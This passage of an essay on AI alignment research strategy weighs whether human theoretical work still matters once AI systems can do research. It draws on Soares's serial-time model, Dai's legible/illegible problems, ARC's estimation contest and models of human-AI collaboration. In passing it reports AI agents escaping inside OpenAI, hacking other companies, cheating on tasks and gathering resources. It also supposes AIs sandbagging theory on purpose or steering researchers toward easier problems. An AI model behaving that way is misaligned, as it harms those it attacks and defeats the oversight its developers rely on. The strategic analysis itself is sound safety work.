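On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

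The Riemann hypothesis was a good test case because Yudkowsky and Soares had used it in their book. Their story of an AI takeover begins with a fictional AI, Sable, that can solve the problem when it finishes training. Yudkowsky called the real proof the obvious "coal mine canary", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky compared it to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line may soon produce uranium that is.

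Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that very capable AI is close, but says that superhuman research arrived before broad real-world autonomy, and that this order is lucky for safety. Claude could have told Alpöge that the problem was too hard and talked him into an easier one, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed, but Claude kept working. Snider takes this as evidence that there is a period, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny, when an AI can do research beyond any human and people can still use it. A commenter replied that this is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but suspected that alignment is considerably harder and that a method robust enough for superintelligence might not exist.

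The proof is evidence against the strictest version of the argument, in which AI becomes capable of superhuman research and of taking over at the same time. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, because a computer can check a proof in Lean, but we have no comparable way to check a theory of human values. Yudkowsky expected the methods to generalise to anything people can definitely test.

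*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Christiano has been right so far that useful AI researchers would come before AIs that could overpower everyone, but an AI much too weak to take over the world can still be a bad choice for running alignment research unsupervised.

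### Theory that extra workers can't speed up

Even if AI help arrives in time to be safe, Soares sees another reason for people to start on theory now: some of it may take years of successive steps.

He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, for example with 180 researchers working for five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. These projects can run at the same time, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, that leaves one spare year. Suppose someone offers to complete all 900 parallel person-years immediately, in exchange for AGI arriving two years sooner. Accepting would be fatal, because it would leave 24 years for work that needs 25.

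Soares's actual view is more complicated, but he does think successive years are the scarce resource. A large group can divide up the work of observing how current models behave, but usually not the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without some researcher spending years rebuilding the relevant ideas. He also thinks that technical fields often develop around subtly bad framings, until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. A field that needs to go through this three times won't manage it in five years, no matter how many people join at the end.

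In Soares's experience, alignment researchers also didn't "stack", so a team four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time. He found that each capable newcomer pushed in a new direction, and he saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's research programme and Christiano's.

A million AI researchers working at human speed wouldn't remove this limit, but AIs that think faster might. At the thirtyfold speed that Greenblatt considers possible, a 25-year project would take ten months. Christiano made a related point when he criticised Yudkowsky's confidence that AIs would have a very alien kind of understanding. He suggested that they might instead understand less than people do and make up for it with much higher serial speed.

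But some of the time doesn't shrink. If people spend *h* years following and checking the work between steps, and the AIs have to wait for them, then the total is

*T* = 25/*s* + *h*.

With *s* = 30 and *h* = 2, the project takes two years and ten months. Making the AIs another ten times faster saves only nine months, because human work now takes up most of the time. Experiments that must run in real time also add to *h*. A developer could reduce *h* by checking less, but it would have to trust the AIs more.

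The Riemann proof suggests how much faster the thinking part can go. In Mowshowitz's timeline, OpenAI announced a result that the work drew on on 6 October, and a more general version of the hypothesis was proved 41 days later, on 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. But Alpöge started with a precise statement of what he had to prove and 150 years of number theory. He also says he chose the general direction, a combination of two quite different ideas, before Claude far outpaced him near the end. In Soares's model, getting to a starting point like that is the slow part of alignment.

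It's unclear whether AIs will be good at replacing a field's bad framings. They learn from what the field has written, so they may inherit its mistakes. But developers might be able to train a new AI with different assumptions in months, whereas a human field has to wait a generation for new researchers. If AIs turn out to be slow at this, an hour people spend on theory now is worth more than an hour spent later, and even unfinished theory might give the AIs something to work from.

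### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, who has written about neglected AI safety problems for years, thinks that solving some safety problems could actually make things worse. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. His argument goes like this:

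1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see that an important safety problem remains open.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders don't wait for problems they can't see, so they may well deploy an AI with illegible problems unsolved.
4. The earlier they deploy, the less time anyone has to solve those problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, for much the same reason that work on AI capabilities does. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. He thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution.

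Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that leaders wait ten years for the solution to a legible problem. Each year there is also a 5% chance that somebody solves an illegible problem that would otherwise be fatal. The chance of solving the illegible problem in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in eight years, that chance falls to about 34%, so their success makes a fatal outcome more likely.

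The calculation depends heavily on the leaders' willingness to wait, which many people who replied to Dai doubted. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy even if somebody showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the leaders in the example deploy after eight years whatever happens, the extra research doesn't reduce the time available for the illegible problem. The chance of solving that problem is then 34% either way, and the extra research means the legible problem is solved too.

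Dai answered that people could restate the argument in terms of whichever safety problems are likely to hold up deployment. That fixes the logic, but the argument may then apply to very little alignment research. His examples of highly legible problems were chatbots that help people build bioweapons or say they want humans to go extinct. But the essay was prompted by the news that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, which made Dai feel "inexplicably bad" even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. One reply argued that Anthropic wouldn't slow down because its model spec, a document about how its AI should behave, was below standard, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as fast with a worse spec.

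Other replies questioned the sharp line between legible and illegible problems. If a problem is partly legible, trying to solve it is probably a good way to make it more legible. Problems also tend to become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate them in real models, so that would be a strange time to stop working on them. Christiano's answer, as Dai reconstructs it, is that some illegible problems have legible ones as prerequisites. People may need to learn how to align current models before they can work out how to align much stronger ones. Dai would then ask whether even less legible problems would be better to work on.

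One commenter thought that many incremental researchers already accept Dai's logic but disagree with him about the facts. These researchers look for problems that AI companies are neglecting now but will care about by the time they deploy transformative AI, and try to have solutions ready. This works if advanced AI makes its own problems obvious. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems. Another commenter suggested leaving most of the philosophy until after AGI, as long as the AGI is corrigible. But they acknowledged that somebody has to decide when and how to correct it, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

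Wentworth objected instead that the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. His main example was training on human feedback. This is his argument about optimisation again, because the training removes the faults that raters can see and rewards the ones they can't. He wasn't much concerned about lost time, and was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly.

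### From theory towards a halt

In practice, these arguments have led their advocates to quite different work, much of it not theoretical. MIRI, a centre of agent foundations in 2016, has changed the most. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. By 2025 MIRI was publicly arguing for a stop to work towards superintelligence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could result in superintelligence.

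Yudkowsky has also denied wanting people to solve alignment on paper. He thinks neither tests on safely weak systems nor clever theory from people as they are now will settle the problem. He advises humanity to "back off and augment", meaning halt AI development and make humans more intelligent first. When the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how augmented humans would solve alignment, he said he had guesses, but that any group still needing his hints should augment further. Someone else complained that this answer was hard on people trying to enter agent foundations, since no science makes every newcomer rediscover its basics.

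Critics have also asked why enormously intelligent humans would be any safer than AIs, given that nobody can read a person's motives from their brain either. The usual answer is that humans already care about one another to some extent, and moderate changes to the brain would probably preserve that. Either way, someone who accepts all of Yudkowsky's case against AI help should probably spend the year working towards a halt rather than on agent foundations.

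Soares has more hope for theory, but not much. He wanted a larger network of people working on agent foundations, but he didn't think it was likely enough to succeed for everyone to rely on it. In 2023 he reviewed some of his ally Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds will tend to form the same concepts. He admired Wentworth for having a vision for solving the whole problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. We may need True Names even if nobody is close to finding them, but if nobody is close, another year of looking is likely to achieve less.

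Dai wants to stop AI development too, and then search patiently for important considerations that everyone has missed. But he thinks MIRI is wrong to focus on a single danger, AI takeover caused by misalignment. If someone announced an alignment breakthrough, the public would see no further reason to stop AI development, and the other problems, which MIRI hadn't explained, would remain.

A long halt would also change the value of theory. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) compares a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, with a fallback in case the race continues. In the fallback, the leading safety-minded companies stop for as long as they lead their rivals, and use the time to do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He prefers the pause, but thinks its supporters have become too scornful of the fallback and are willing to wreck it for slightly better odds of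 a pause.

Soares's 25-year projects fit easily inside a pause of that length, but in the fallback they would have to fit inside a lead of perhaps two to six months. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if nobody slows down. On that schedule, people who start a 25-year project today can finish it themselves only if there is a halt. Otherwise AIs will have to do most of it.

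## The case for starting theory that AI systems can finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that even if AIs will end up doing most of the work, people should still work on theory that would take humans decades to make practical, because they can direct future AI researchers towards a research programme even if it is hopelessly incomplete. If nobody has started the programme, people will have to rely much more on the AIs' own judgement about what to work on.

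The arguments for theory in the previous section mostly began from doubts about AI help. Nesov instead argues for doing theory now because he expects AIs to do the research. Someone who expects advanced AI in two years can also accept his argument, though they will have less partial progress to pass on.

He had agent foundations and decision theory particularly in mind. Interpretability could plausibly be useful soon anyway, so it doesn't need this defence. The immediate aim of theoretical work is to understand a question well enough to write a prompt that would send an AI in a useful direction.

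This only works with AI systems that are trustworthy but not excellent judges of what alignment needs. Excellent judges would find the good directions themselves, and a better prompt wouldn't help much with untrustworthy systems, because they could do the theory badly on purpose. One reply to Nesov accused him of assuming that AIs able to help this much would have few goals of their own, and another called the argument "cope". But there could well be a period when AIs do research skilfully and honestly but are poor at choosing questions. OpenAI's agents in August 2026 were at least skilled at research and poor at choosing questions, since they did a great deal of work and very little high-level planning.

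Another commenter compared theory with research on ageing, where collecting more years of data now will make it easier for AI to take over. The comparison isn't very close, because a fast AI could redo a theorist's year of reasoning in days, while nobody can make research subjects age faster. Early theory therefore has to be valuable mainly for the direction it gives.

### Is a half-finished theory worth the time?

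Charbel-Raphaël, a critic who replied to Nesov, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He agreed that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing. But if powerful AI is only months or a few years away, working on that paper takes time away from aligning existing models or from policy. He also worried that AIs might build on a flawed theory and entrench its mistakes, in which case it might be better to give them less guidance, perhaps only about research methods and how to verify results. And he suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would like an argument that their current work still matters.

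The tenfold figure is a guess, and the comparison also depends on how valuable theory was to begin with. The suspicion about motives is fair. But a theorist who took Nesov seriously would have to change how they work, because notes that make sense to a few colleagues may be of little use to an AI continuing the project.

Paul Christiano gives a more detailed version of the case in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which explains why he returned to running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. He puts a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, people would need a new approach, and he thinks even a great effort to gain more time would probably get them months or years, not decades.

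He expects those months to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up much of people's attention. AIs would speed everything up somewhat, but their conceptual research might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. People would find it hardest to take on ambitious projects that nobody had already systematised. Even if the AIs were very competent, people might not understand solutions in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to trust them. Early theory could therefore help people judge the AIs' work, as well as helping to direct it.

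Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its next few years of work will reduce the risk by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He is not a neutral judge, but he also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He doesn't want most of the field to join him, and thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a bit of effort on the most promising new methods. So he and Charbel-Raphaël may mainly disagree about whether a few more people should do theory.

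### What ARC could hand over

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without waiting to observe a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Seeing it happen would take about 10¹⁸ random tests. But somebody who understands that the conditions are independent can measure each with about three million tests and multiply the results. ARC would then train the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably small.

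A useful handover would start with definitions. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never relies on assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Michael Winer of ARC admitted in June 2026 that this isn't a clear definition, and he used examples to get the idea across. One of them concerns the whole numbers up to *N* = 2³⁰. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average of λ, someone could check *m* random numbers and calculate

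(1/*m*) Σ λ(*i*).

This isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that the other numbers are like the ones in the sample. Alternatively, they could start by assuming that the +1s and −1s balance, and that one value reveals nothing about the others. Each number they check then corrects the estimate only for itself, which gives

(1/*N*) Σ λ(*i*).

Suppose that 1,000 checked numbers include 40 more +1s than −1s. The first estimate is 0.04 and the second is about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is much better. The second estimate could be terrible if the starting assumptions were false, but ARC is betting that there would then be an explanation that could repair it. Winer noted that nobody had yet proved the second assumption, but that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

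Winer also listed what ARC would need for its whole plan, and some of it was much readier to pass on than the rest.

| What ARC needs | How ready it was in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimates for many kinds of system | Precise problems that academics could take on separately |
| Ways to find the structure that training adds, and use it to improve the estimates | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understood |
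| A way to handle real-world inputs | Bounded technical questions, but with too much background to give to outsiders |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | Very little recent work |
| A way to tell when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise mathematical statement |

ARC has already tried handing over part of the first row. In 2026 it launched a public contest with AIcrowd, in which entrants receive the weights of a random neural network and estimate its average output over random inputs. They aim to minimise the squared error within a fixed limit on computation. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, partly to see what the models could contribute.

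A network with a single unit shows why analysis can beat testing. The unit receives a random number from a standard bell curve and outputs it if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from test runs would take about 340,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.001. For larger networks, ARC's method carries the mean, the variance and some further corrections from each layer to the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this works well for wide networks but breaks down as they get deeper. The paper also suggests the method could make some kinds of training much more efficient, so even this piece of theory might speed up capabilities.

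The contest had a precise criterion of success, but that wasn't enough to produce the kind of method ARC wanted. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, which the rules allowed but ARC hoped to improve on. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give ARC's kind of method a better chance. They also banned computation that their scoring software couldn't count.

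ARC awards a separate prize to the method it thinks most improves its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) give less credit for opaque code optimised by a language model, and ask entrants to label any language-model explanations they haven't checked. An AI told only to maximise the score could do very well without teaching ARC much, so researchers who hand over the work also have to explain what they hope to learn.

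The record should include failed attempts too. One entrant used a language model to help compile *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which lists dead ends with measurements. For example, the gain from one of ARC's methods fell from a factor of 46 on networks four layers deep to 1.3 at 32 layers. But some methods were wrongly recorded as failures. Several entrants had found that a correction made their estimates worse, because the standard derivation had a sign error. With the right sign, applying the correction at the last step made the estimate about ten times better. An AI that read only the original conclusions would have ruled out a correction that works. The record also has a large gap, because the leading entrants published nothing about their methods.

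An AI could check some of this formally, for example by writing a Lean proof that a method reaches a given accuracy with fewer operations than sampling. Formalising the derivation would have exposed the sign error. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating research that can be checked with experiments or formal methods, and he hopes to use that research to help automate the rest.

But ARC can't use a proof-checker to determine whether "mechanistic" is the right concept, or whether a definition of good behaviour matches what people want. Alex Altair notes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that mathematics can be valid without reflecting anything in reality. This is a bigger obstacle for agent foundations than for ARC's contest, because most of the work in agent foundations is finding the right definitions.

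One reply to Nesov concluded that people most need to prepare a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work, which favours projects where people can do the hard part first. By that standard, ARC's handover is far from ready, because random networks are the easy part. Real models have structure from training, and ARC understands the second row of the table least.

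The handover should also include the case against a programme. ARC's own website links to posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to its agenda. One worry is that some of what a model learns, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", may have no deeper explanation. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender replied that one could raise similar objections to ordinary training, which also has to balance memorising facts against compressing them into a theory. An AI that knows about this dispute is less likely to entrench a mistake, which partly answers Charbel-Raphaël.

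### Who would run the AI researchers?

Even an excellent handover is useless unless someone assigns AI researchers to it. Nikola Jurkovic argued that an AI company's agents are unlikely to pursue a programme that its leaders don't respect, unless the agents see its value themselves and persuade the leaders. He concluded that theorists should work hard to gain credibility and to develop a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also recommended building good relations with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. He thought engineering-heavy projects could wait until AI makes engineering cheap, though he admitted that such projects sometimes earn a programme respect.

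Wentworth thought this was "entirely the wrong picture". He said that no company stays far ahead for long, so if just one keeps selling something close to the best model, outside researchers can use it for their own programmes without anybody's permission. He thought theorists should spend less effort on persuading company leaders and more on learning to use AI researchers well.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still have far more computing power, and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could automate research. Theory outside the companies might speed up and still not keep up with capabilities. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling to customers, or that computing power would be what limits alignment research.

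Thane Ruthenis suggested that most AI companies might stop offering their best models to the public, because past some level of capability, models could be so useful for cyberattacks that public access would bring lawsuits and political pressure. They might sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

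Part of this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its latest model as too dangerous to release, as Kai Williams explained in an article that Fred Talks (2026) reprinted. At the end of the year, outsiders can still buy very capable models, but the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves.

Wentworth is right about work like ARC's contest. One entrant commented on *A technique census of Phase 1* that his setup of commercial AI tools had done most of the work and he had been "kind of worthless" himself. The entrant didn't need the support of any company's leaders. But Christiano isn't relying on public access alone. In *Returning to ARC* he advertises for an "automation lead", whose duties include getting access to models and computing power, and he spends some of his own time advising AI developers.

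Outsiders can probably make a lot of progress with public models on problems as well defined as the contest's. The vaguer parts of a programme need better judgement, so they would benefit most from the models that companies hold back. Since Nesov's argument is mainly about those parts, Jurkovic's advice matters more for agent foundations than for the contest. Ruthenis hoped that a friendly organisation would arrange early access to the best research models and share it with a range of trusted alignment researchers. Theorists would then not each have to persuade a company on their own, but they would still have to convince whoever chooses the researchers.

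## How to value work done before AI can help

A year of human alignment research now may add little if AI systems end up doing nine tenths of the total. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) that how much it adds depends on how human and AI work combine.

### Do human and AI work add or multiply?

In his additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does more, and the problem is solved if the total is large enough. In his multiplicative model, people become managers of AI "grad students". Progress then depends on how well they direct the AIs and judge the results, so better human understanding makes all the AI work more useful.

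Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people do *H* = 10 units of work and AI systems do *A* = 90. Raising *H* by 10% increases *H* + *A* by 1%, from 100 to 101, and *H* × *A* by 10%, from 900 to 990. If *A* later grows to 900, the same extra human work adds about 0.1% in the additive model but still 10% in the multiplicative one.

Gietelink Oldenziel says that in the multiplicative model, the research experience people gain today will be worth ten times as much output at crunch time, the period when AI can do much of the research but dangerous systems are close. But that extra output doesn't increase safety tenfold. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gives a rule of thumb that when people can't guess a problem's difficulty to within several orders of magnitude, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work *x*. One more unit of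 work therefore adds about *k*/*x* to that chance, where *k* is a constant.

Without AI, an extra unit of human work today is worth *k*/10 in the example. In the additive model, the 90 units of AI work cut that tenfold, to *k*/100. In the multiplicative model, log(*H* × *A*) = log *H* + log *A*, so the extra unit is still worth *k*/10 however large *A* becomes.

Most research is probably somewhere in between. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. With equal weights on the two kinds of work, a standard formula for output is

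*Q* = (½*H*ʳ + ½*A*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where σ = 1/(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 1 this behaves like a sum. As *r* approaches 0 it approaches √(*H* × *A*), which behaves like the product except that each percentage gain is about half as large. With the same made-up numbers, 10% more human work has these effects:

| How easily AI work replaces human work | Gain when *A* = 90 | Gain when *A* = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (*r* = 1) | 1% | 0.1% |
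| Fairly easily (*r* = ½) | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Less easily (*r* → 0) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| With difficulty (*r* = −1) | 8.9% | 9.9% |

In the last row, people are a severe bottleneck. Ten units of human work and 90 of AI work produce an output of 18, and more AI work could never raise it above 20. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses *r* = −1 as its example of low substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, but does not measure, that σ is below 1 across the tasks in AI research, which would put the field in the lower part of the table.

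Bottlenecks can also move. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites the economist Jones, who argues that research steps that are hard to improve will limit what AI can add. It also cites a model in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single value of σ. *Does AI speed up research?* explains a comparison that Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, make between an AI research agent and a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. If research is like that, picking high apples this year adds to the harvest, but picking low ones adds very little because the robot would pick them anyway.

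An experiment could show which model is more accurate. Researchers could give the same AI to an expert and a novice, then repeat the test with a more capable AI. The expert's lead should stay about the same size if human and AI work add, and grow in proportion to the AI's capability if they multiply. A shrinking lead would suggest that the AI is replacing the expertise. The results would be much easier to score for code than for theory.

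The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post found language models useful only when he asked about something he almost knew already, because they usually gave several convincing wrong answers before the right one. He described the models as multiplying competence, and added that some people's competence might be negative. If so, more AI would make those people's research worse.

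Another reply agreed that human oversight would be the bottleneck, but disagreed about what people should do about it. Someone who wants AIs to solve a particular problem can study that problem to become a better supervisor, or work on scalable oversight so that developers can use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. The reply favoured scalable oversight because it predicted that expert supervision wouldn't be the bottleneck for long, and because better oversight would help with whatever problems people want AIs to solve.

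Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe scientifically, so "the same risk" has no real meaning without the fundamental progress he wants people to make. The other side suggested treating two deployment plans as equally risky if a safety team is equally worried about both. This makes the comparison usable, but it depends on the team's judgement. If the team misunderstands the risk, better monitoring could lead it to deploy a more dangerous model without being any more worried.

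### When is it better to wait?

In *You should delay engineering heavy research* (2025), the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka makes a New Year's resolution not to start a large project without a clear reason to do it now. He compares AI research to space travel, where a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 because the later probe would have better engines.

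Paleka suggests assuming that coding time halves every year. Suppose a project needs *C* years of coding at today's speed and can't switch to better tools partway through. Someone who starts after *t* years will finish at

*T* = *t* + *C*/2ᵗ.

Waiting makes a project finish sooner only if it cuts the coding time by more than the time spent waiting. If the coding would take *C* years starting now, that time initially shrinks by *C* ln 2 years per year of waiting, so *C* has to be more than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 years. For a three-year project, the best plan is to wait about a year and finish two and a half years from now. Below the threshold, waiting reduces the labour but delays the finish. After a year's wait, a one-year project takes only six months of coding, but it finishes in month 18 instead of month 12.

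Gottbrath and colleagues derived the same result for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which gives a threshold of 18/ln 2, or 26 months. *Computational Asteroseismology* turned this into a rule that nobody should attempt a computation that would take longer than that with present technology.

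Unlike a space probe, which can't change its engine on the way, a research team can adopt a better coding assistant whenever one comes out, as Paleka acknowledges. If the team can always switch, starting now never makes it finish later. Its three-year project would take about 19 months if it started today, and would finish in month 24 if it started a year from now. The later start would require only 12 months of coding, so the team would save seven months of work but finish five months later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the team has something better to do and nobody urgently needs the result.

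Coding is also the part of the work that AI is speeding up fastest. Paleka thought AI had improved more slowly at generating ideas. Suppose a project needs one year of thinking and two of coding, again without switching tools. Coding first takes three years, but thinking first takes two, because the coding time halves during the year of thinking. Thinking first works only if the thinking doesn't depend on experimental results, and often it does.

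A similar proposal, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, advises researchers to write plans for their big projects and do smaller ones first. It says that doing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two is often better than spending seven months on the big one. The big project would finish a month later, but the small ones would be done too. This requires the time needed for the big project to fall from seven months to two within half a year, whereas at Paleka's rate it would only fall to about five.

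Paleka looked back at his 2024 papers and judged that half were mistimed. One came from a competition in which teams tried to get language models to reveal secrets. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the models were soon out of date, so he thought the same paper could be done much more efficiently in 2026. He also thought a 56-page paper on AI forecasting might have been better as a quick 15-page one. But he was glad he hadn't delayed a paper on stealing part of a commercial language model, since people should normally report security holes right away. Other good reasons not to wait included unblocking other researchers, informing a policy debate, and introducing a research agenda that takes time to spread.

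One commenter concluded that safety researchers should prepare for a sprint just before AI becomes too strong to control, but worried that they might misjudge the moment and start too late. The formula leaves out that risk. It gives the date a project finishes, but waiting has no benefit if people needed the result before then.

### Early work on direction and capacity

Coding speed is only one reason the timing of work matters. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considers when to work on dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's future. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Early researchers may work on the wrong problem, on something others would have done anyway, or on something later tools will make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific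 research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as it would be later.

Ord had three main reasons for doing other kinds of work early. People who find out that a field is heading in the wrong direction do more good the sooner they find out. A researcher or organisation that improves its skills early has longer to use them. And an hour spent on growth can produce many more hours later. Ord thought an early hour of building a movement could very well yield a hundred extra hours. He guessed early work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable as usual, so if both his guesses were right, it would be a hundred times as valuable as early specific research.

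But he was writing when the median AI expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so growth had decades to compound. It has much less time now. Nearsightedness should also be less of a problem, and people lose less by working on specific problems early, if Christiano is right about how little will change. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that his 2016 sketch of advanced AI is a good description of 2026, and he suspects that less will change between now and broadly superhuman AI than in the last ten years. He wouldn't bet on researchers getting useful inspiration from watching current methods fail. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to happen between a model that hacks a company for reward and one that tries to take over a government.

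Ord gave another reason for starting early: some research needs many successive steps. He was least certain about this reason, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25-year projects in Soares's toy model.

He also accepted that some early technical research could show whether a risk is real, make the field more respectable, or attract people to it. These are reasonable arguments for a small amount of work on a complete solution. For example, if ARC learns within a year that its approach fails, other theorists can avoid spending years on it. They are much weaker arguments for having most of the field's researchers work on a complete solution.

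In a postscript, Ord added that Cotton-Barratt had given him a major reason to do more direct work early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have mattered more. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of extra work on the early scenario relative to the late one is the product of three ratios, for which he used median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

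- The early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see the problem more clearly.
- The late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total, so an extra unit would count for ten times as much in the early one.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. In a second model, which assumed that work attracts more work, work on the late scenario was about 50% more valuable. The individual estimates varied enough to change the answer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly recommends weighing how likely each scenario is against how much work can achieve in it, rather than assuming that work on the early one is always more valuable.

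The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about AI help. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that people do 10 units of work and that AI will add 990 units with 90% probability but only 10 units otherwise. In the additive model, an extra human unit is worth *k*/1000 in the first case and *k*/20 in the second. Its expected value is

0.9 × *k*/1000 + 0.1 × *k*/20 = 0.0059*k*.

About 85% of that comes from the unlikely case in which AI helps very little. Someone who planned around the average amount of AI help, 892 units, would estimate about 0.0011*k*, which is too low by a factor of five.

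The kind of work this favours depends on why AI might help so little. If dangerous systems arrive before AI can do much research, people will need methods that already work on models close to today's, so incremental work looks better. Theory looks better if there is plenty of time but nobody can trust what the AIs produce, or if governments halt AI development for decades. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that people who are this uncertain consider the portfolio of work as a whole.

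Funders face a similar choice between paying for work now and investing the money to pay for work later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool for calculating the best schedule, and tentatively concludes that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. A funder who expects AI labour to become very cheap has a stronger reason to save than one who expects only interest, but should also ask whether the money will still buy anything useful by then.

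### Does the discount apply to all research?

Anthony DiGiovanni works on s-risks, which are risks of astronomical suffering. He often heard that this research matters less than alignment research, because people can leave it to aligned AIs if alignment goes well, and have little hope of influencing the future if it doesn't. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, he points out that AI companies and several leading alignment researchers also plan to leave much of alignment to AIs. So if future AI labour makes s-risk research less valuable today, it should also make alignment research less valuable.

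He lists three common reasons for people to do some alignment research anyway:

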